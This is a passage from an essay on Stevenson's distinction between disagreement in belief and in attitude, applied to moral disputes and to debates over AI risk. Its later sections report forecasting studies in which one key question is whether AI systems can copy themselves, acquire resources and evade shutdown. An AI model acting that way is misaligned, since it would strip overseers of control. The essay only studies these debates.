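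This allows two people to contradict each other without either being mistaken by their own standards. Ridge thought a similar idea might supplement his account of advice. Dreier replied that the idea gives the right verdicts but doesn't explain what about the two people's states of mind puts them in disagreement. A philosopher who starts from attitudes, as Stevenson did, still needs to explain this.

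More recent proposals explain disagreement by the function of attitudes. Neil Sinclair held in 2021 that two people disagree when their states of mind cannot both fulfil their functions. A belief's function is to represent the world accurately, and an attitude's is to bring something about. Critics pointed out that, on this account, someone who believes it will rain disagrees with someone who merely wants it to stay dry. Bernard's thesis amends the account so that normative judgements are in disagreement when they cannot jointly bring about the relevant states of mind in one particular agent. If Caesar and Brutus differ over whether Caesar should go or stay at home, they disagree because Caesar cannot decide to do both.

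### What ordinary speakers count as disagreement

Khoo and Knobe tested whether people see disagreement only where they think someone must be wrong. Participants read that a man named Dylan had stabbed a random passer-by to try out a new knife. A character named Jim said that Dylan had done something morally wrong, and another character said that he hadn't. Depending on the version, the other character came from Jim's culture, belonged to an Amazonian tribe or was an extraterrestrial.

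Each participant read one version and rated one statement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement). For some, the statement was that at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect. For others, it was that it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No" or, in the second experiment, that the two speakers disagreed. The third experiment added a factual dispute with an extraterrestrial about whether Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter. The table gives the mean ratings.

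| Experiment | Other speaker and topic | Rejection apt, or speakers disagree | At least one must be incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (248 people) | Same culture, stabbing | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | Amazonian, stabbing | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | Extraterrestrial, stabbing | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 2 (521 people) | Same culture, stabbing | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | Amazonian, stabbing | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | Extraterrestrial, stabbing | 5.8 | 4.2 |
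| 3 (299 people) | Extraterrestrial, stabbing | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | Extraterrestrial, Napoleon | 5.6 | 5.2 |

In the extraterrestrial case, people were much more willing to say that the speakers disagreed about the stabbing than that one of them had to be incorrect. The gap was small and not statistically significant in the Napoleon case. Khoo and Knobe concluded that a theory of moral language should allow for moral disagreements in which both claims could be true. They suggested that such speakers make incompatible proposals about what to accept in their conversation. This is similar to Stevenson's example of two people, one of whom proposes going to the cinema and the other to the symphony.

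The evidence is weaker for ordinary disputes, in which both speakers come from the same culture. For these, the first experiment found no significant difference between the two questions, and the second found a modest one. The difference seemed to grow with the distance between the speakers' cultures, but this trend was not significant in either experiment. Ratings of 3.7 to 4.2 are also close to the middle of the scale, so participants were hardly confident that both speakers could be right. Each participant answered only one question, so the averages do not show how many people would have given both answers.

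Participants may also have taken "incorrect" to mean "unjustified", but Khoo and Knobe pointed to an earlier study in which people called a justified but false statement incorrect, which suggests that people use the word for falsehood. Khoo and Knobe were studying how people use words, and did not assume that the participants' answers were true. The results do not favour emotivism in particular, since a relativist who thinks that moral claims are true or false by each culture's standards would expect much the same pattern. According to Finlay (2017), evidence of this kind has led some philosophers to say that absolutists, rather than relativists, now have some explaining to do.

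### Keeping the distinction without emotivism

Stevenson's theory of meaning faces a difficulty that does not affect his distinction. Consider the sentence "If it is wrong to underpay the workers, it is wrong to delay the raise." Someone undecided about the workers' pay can say this without disapproving of anything. If she later decides that it is wrong to underpay them, she can infer that it is wrong to delay the raise, but the inference is valid only if "wrong" means the same thing throughout. An emotivist must therefore explain what the word means in the if-clause, where it expresses no disapproval.

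Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem. Stevenson could say that "wrong" keeps its tendency to express disapproval even when a speaker isn't using it that way, much as he held that a word's meaning stays fixed while its purposes vary. But he would still have to explain why it is inconsistent to accept both premises and reject the conclusion. Whatever the solution, the union and the company want different wages, and they would even if they had no moral words.

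Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, observes that people who believe in objective moral truths can agree with non-cognitivists that clashes of desire typically accompany moral disagreements. If Jane thinks that eating meat is wrong and Eric thinks that it is not, a realist will say that one of them has a false belief, and may add that they want different things. Relativists who hold that both statements can be true may borrow Stevenson's account and say that Jane and Eric disagree because their attitudes clash.

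Stevenson's reply to Moore even weakens one argument for non-cognitivism. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics*, examine arguments that infer from a genuine disagreement that the speakers mean the same thing by their words. R. M. Hare argued this way about a missionary and a cannibal who both use "good", and concluded that its meaning lies in the desire-like attitude it expresses. But if people can disagree simply because their attitudes clash, the missionary and the cannibal might disagree even if they mean different things by "good".

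The cognitivist must reject Stevenson's claim that moral disagreement is *essentially* disagreement in attitude, and will say that the beliefs in dispute can include moral beliefs as well as beliefs about prices or the cost of living. If the union and the company agree about the risk to jobs and differ only over how much weight it deserves, she can accept that no economic study will settle the dispute and still hold that one side gives the risk the wrong weight. Calling the dispute one of values therefore does not show that it has no correct answer.

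## Telling factual from value disputes in arguments over AI risk

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) may disagree about what will happen, what would be worth risking, or both. Two groups of researchers have tried to find out whether these disagreements are in belief, attitude, or both, though neither group uses Stevenson's theory. One analysed interviews, and the other brought opponents together.

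### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series largely about science and technology, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions and their supporting premises, then sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. In Stevenson's terms, people who differ over facts, forecasts or causes disagree in belief, while disagreement in attitude is most likely to appear in the evaluations.

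The models then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' arguments on the same topic, even if the speakers had never met. Where two conclusions conflicted, the models searched for premises that made incompatible claims about the same thing. Koçak and colleagues call such a conflict between premises a root divergence if it is independent of the others, and a derivative one if resolving its root would remove it. A root divergence may be a crux, but nobody asked the speakers whether giving up their premise would change their minds.

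The table compares what the speakers talked about with where they diverged. All figures are percentages. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Debate | Share of | Causal | Forecast | Current fact | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Premises | 28.6 | 10.7 | 38.6 | 16.6 |
| Existential risk | Root divergences | 40.1 | 25.7 | 19.0 | 11.1 |
| Jobs | Premises | 29.0 | 18.9 | 33.8 | 15.8 |
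| Jobs | Root divergences | 37.8 | 47.8 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| AI companionship | Premises | 24.0 | 12.1 | 34.2 | 25.6 |
| AI companionship | Root divergences | 42.3 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 33.4 |

Koçak and colleagues describe the 33.4 per cent as a share of all divergences, not just root ones. Guests often talked about current facts but seldom disagreed about them. On existential risk, the danger that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, they disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. On jobs, the main question was whether AI would repeat the history of earlier technologies, which destroyed many jobs and created more. Companionship was the only topic on which values and definitions divided people more often than expected from their share of the premises. That debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and neither difference was statistically significant.

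The computer scientist Yann LeCun told Fridman that the catastrophic risks were overstated and manageable. He expected superintelligence to emerge gradually, and thought people's own AI assistants would block manipulative systems the way spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, and that humanity would get no second chance. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, so Koçak and colleagues found no clash of values here. The two disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether its failures will be recoverable.

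Yampolskiy and LeCun may disagree in attitude, even though their dispute looks like disagreement in belief. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety. LeCun could accept that and still think the remaining risk worth taking. They would then differ over how much safety is enough.

Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the reductions she had measured, but objected that real human interaction is preferable. Koçak and colleagues attributed the whole dispute to differing evaluations. Someone could also use a persuasive definition here. Saying that *genuine* connection needs a human partner denies Kuyda's product the praise that phrase carries, without disputing her data.

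Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate many jobs. They disagree in belief about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without policies to help them. They also disagree in attitude about whether the transition is desirable given the threat to social stability, and whether a change that helps people on average calls for urgent action for those it hurts. Better evidence on wages and employment might settle the factual dispute, but Dalio might still call for an emergency plan.

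### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. They also estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

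The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI.

Each group could list most of the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. However, one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary noticed that the sceptics left out the argument the concerned group had put first, that human *survival* would require many things to go right.

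Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for cruxes, questions usually answerable by 2030 whose answers could be expected to change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A sceptic known as Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9 per cent. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would widen. If they did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4 per cent. Both thought evaluators would probably not find these abilities, so on average the gap would shrink, but only by about one percentage point, or roughly 5 per cent of the gap.

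That question stays open until 31 December 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues do not appear to have polled the participants again. Both groups expected some striking advances to make little difference to their estimates. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20 per cent if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, and at 23.75 per cent if it did not. The median sceptic expected to put it at 0.12 and 0.10 per cent respectively.

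In a larger tournament that the institute held in 2022, four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups had been equally accurate overall, so neither yet has grounds to defer to the other.

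Much of the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned participants in 2023 was about timing, which is a matter of belief. They agreed more about the distant future. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30 per cent chance of very bad outcomes from AI, such as extinction or a halving of the population, over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40 per cent chance. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450.

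### Whether values matter as little as they seem to

Koçak and colleagues consider the objection that values seem to play little part in arguments over AI risk only because speakers leave them unstated. The models classified 42.5 per cent of evaluative premises as unstated. The researchers reply that the models recovered these premises and included them in the comparison. They add that the forecasters had months in which hidden values could have surfaced, and that the disagreement was still about causes and forecasts.

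The evidence from the forecasters is weaker support than this suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them for probabilities and then asked what would change those estimates. How much a person minds extinction does not affect how likely it is, so a difference in values would be a poor crux for a forecast, even if it mattered greatly to a decision.

Participants could also disagree about the odds but agree about what to do. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high. This is nearly the reverse of John and his mother's disagreement about football.

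The podcast study is also more likely to find disagreement in belief because LeCun and Yampolskiy both drew conclusions about what is likely or possible. A conclusion such as "the risk is overstated" is factual, unlike "development should pause". If they had argued for and against a pause, each would have needed a premise about what is worth risking.

The models also set aside pairs of conclusions that one person could consistently hold. This removed 18 per cent of the optimist–pessimist pairs on existential risk and about three quarters of those on companionship. For example, someone can believe both that chatbots comfort the bereaved and that they isolate teenagers, so the test would discard that pair, even though the speaker who draws the first conclusion may favour AI companions and the speaker who draws the second may oppose them.

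Unstated values are another difficulty. The models fill a gap in an argument with a premise it needs, on the assumption that the speaker is coherent. Almost anyone would accept the premise "Extinction would be terrible." People may disagree about *how* terrible it would be compared with a long delay in curing cancer, but their premises need not be incompatible. The union and the company in the wage dispute could both have said that job losses are bad. Two human reviewers found nothing invented in 200 of the extracted arguments, but a reviewer cannot tell from a transcript how much weight a speaker gives to something he never mentions.

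Attitudes may also have shaped the forecasts, as they shaped beliefs about capital punishment in Liu and Ditto's experiments. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible reason why the forecasts changed so little after extensive discussion.

People in a dispute may disagree about what kind of dispute it is. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of posts on a forum for effective altruists, Barnett says that the case for slowing AI depends on questionable empirical assumptions. He reports that a prominent effective altruist called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI company. Barnett thought they were having a measured academic disagreement, but the accusation did not address his forecasts.

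### Disputes over what counts as evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

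*Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates*, a forum post based on its author's impressions of the literature, describes similar disputes. People disagree about whether to act on a chain of reasoning or wait for empirical proof, whether to judge a case by its own details or by the record of broadly similar cases, and how far to defer to experts.

Some disputes over AI risk do not fit easily into either of Stevenson's classes. Two people can know the same facts about AI, both want humanity to survive, and still give very different odds that it will, because they trust different kinds of argument. They disagree in belief, but neither can point to a fact that would settle the matter. For example, in their comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, Koçak and colleagues classify as factual the question of whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to dangers that allow no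 recovery. But the two men could agree about every event in that history and still disagree about whether it applies.

A dispute about standards of evidence may be partly factual. If long arguments about the future have usually turned out wrong, that is a reason to distrust the next one, and the Forecasting Research Institute would like to know whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast less accurately. But anyone checking the record must decide which past arguments resemble the present one, and the two sides are likely to disagree about that too. Attitudes may also affect the dispute, since someone who fears a missed catastrophe more than a false alarm will act on weaker evidence. Stevenson thought judgements about good moral reasons were value judgements. But if judgements about good evidence were too, almost every scientific controversy would be partly a disagreement in attitude,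 which would blur the contrast he wanted to draw between ethics and science.

It is also uncertain whether the two groups had different standards. One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a longer argument than someone who expects past trends to continue. Another pointed out that the concerned participants might not reason this way about other subjects.

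Recognising such a dispute still helps in practice, because another argument of the kind that one side distrusts will probably not persuade that side. The sceptics barely responded to theoretical arguments, but the median sceptic expected to raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, if evaluators found AI systems capable of copying themselves and evading shutdown.

### The same odds and different verdicts

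Some writers on AI say they would accept a noticeably higher risk of catastrophe in return for faster progress. They often also dispute the usual forecasts, which makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from their values. An economic model can help by holding the forecasts fixed.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society deciding how long to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and brings a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, a risk figure Jones chose for illustration. Whether another year is worth the risk depends on how much people value being alive, which he measures as the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American the ratio is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The society should stop when the ratio reaches 10, because a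 1 per cent chance of losing something worth ten years' consumption then cancels out the 10 per cent gain.

How soon that happens depends on a preference parameter, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If *γ* is 1, the ratio rises only with the logarithm of consumption. To raise it from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. If *γ* is 2, the ratio rises linearly with consumption, and consumption needs to grow by just 57 per cent for the same rise.

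| Yearly risk | *γ* | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Two advisers who accepted the 1 per cent figure but held different values of *γ* would disagree about policy. One would run AI for 40 years and the other for less than five. But if both came to believe the yearly risk was 2 per cent, they would agree to stop at once. A change in belief can therefore end a dispute between people whose attitudes still differ.

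Economists can estimate *γ* from people's behaviour. Two economists who reach different estimates disagree in belief, although their beliefs are about attitudes. A society with the right estimate must still decide whether to gamble with extinction on the same terms as with income. Jones's model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though he notes that many people feel otherwise.

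The verdict also depends on medical facts. In a second version of the model, the society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. With *γ* at 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent to gain 10 per cent growth, and up to 29 per cent if AI would also halve the death rate.

The prospect of longer lives is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares the decision about when to build superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97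 per cent.

In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, and the best delay depends on what they care about. People who are more averse to risk should generally wait longer. So should people who care less about the distant future, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that their impatience makes them want it sooner. Other things being equal, people who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, even if they all accept the same forecasts. Stevenson had suggested that differences in social position might sustain this kind of disagreement.

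These results count only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom leaves the impersonal standard, which also counts future generations, for later work, but he cites his own earlier finding that very long delays can be best by that standard if they make extinction less likely. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a writer who appears to be Bostrom told a critic that he would not call the narrower standard correct or endorse it all things considered, but thought it worth examining as one part of a more complex view.

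Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent "given the present circumstances". He is 58 and fears AI may kill him before he reaches 65, so his attitude seems to depend partly on his forecast. But a gloomy forecast alone does not answer Bostrom's argument. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching at once is a good bet for people now alive even if it has a 50 per cent chance of killing them all. A critic who accepts those odds must either dispute other facts, such as the 1,400 years or how much safer a delay would make the launch, or object to judging the matter by the life expectancy of people now alive.
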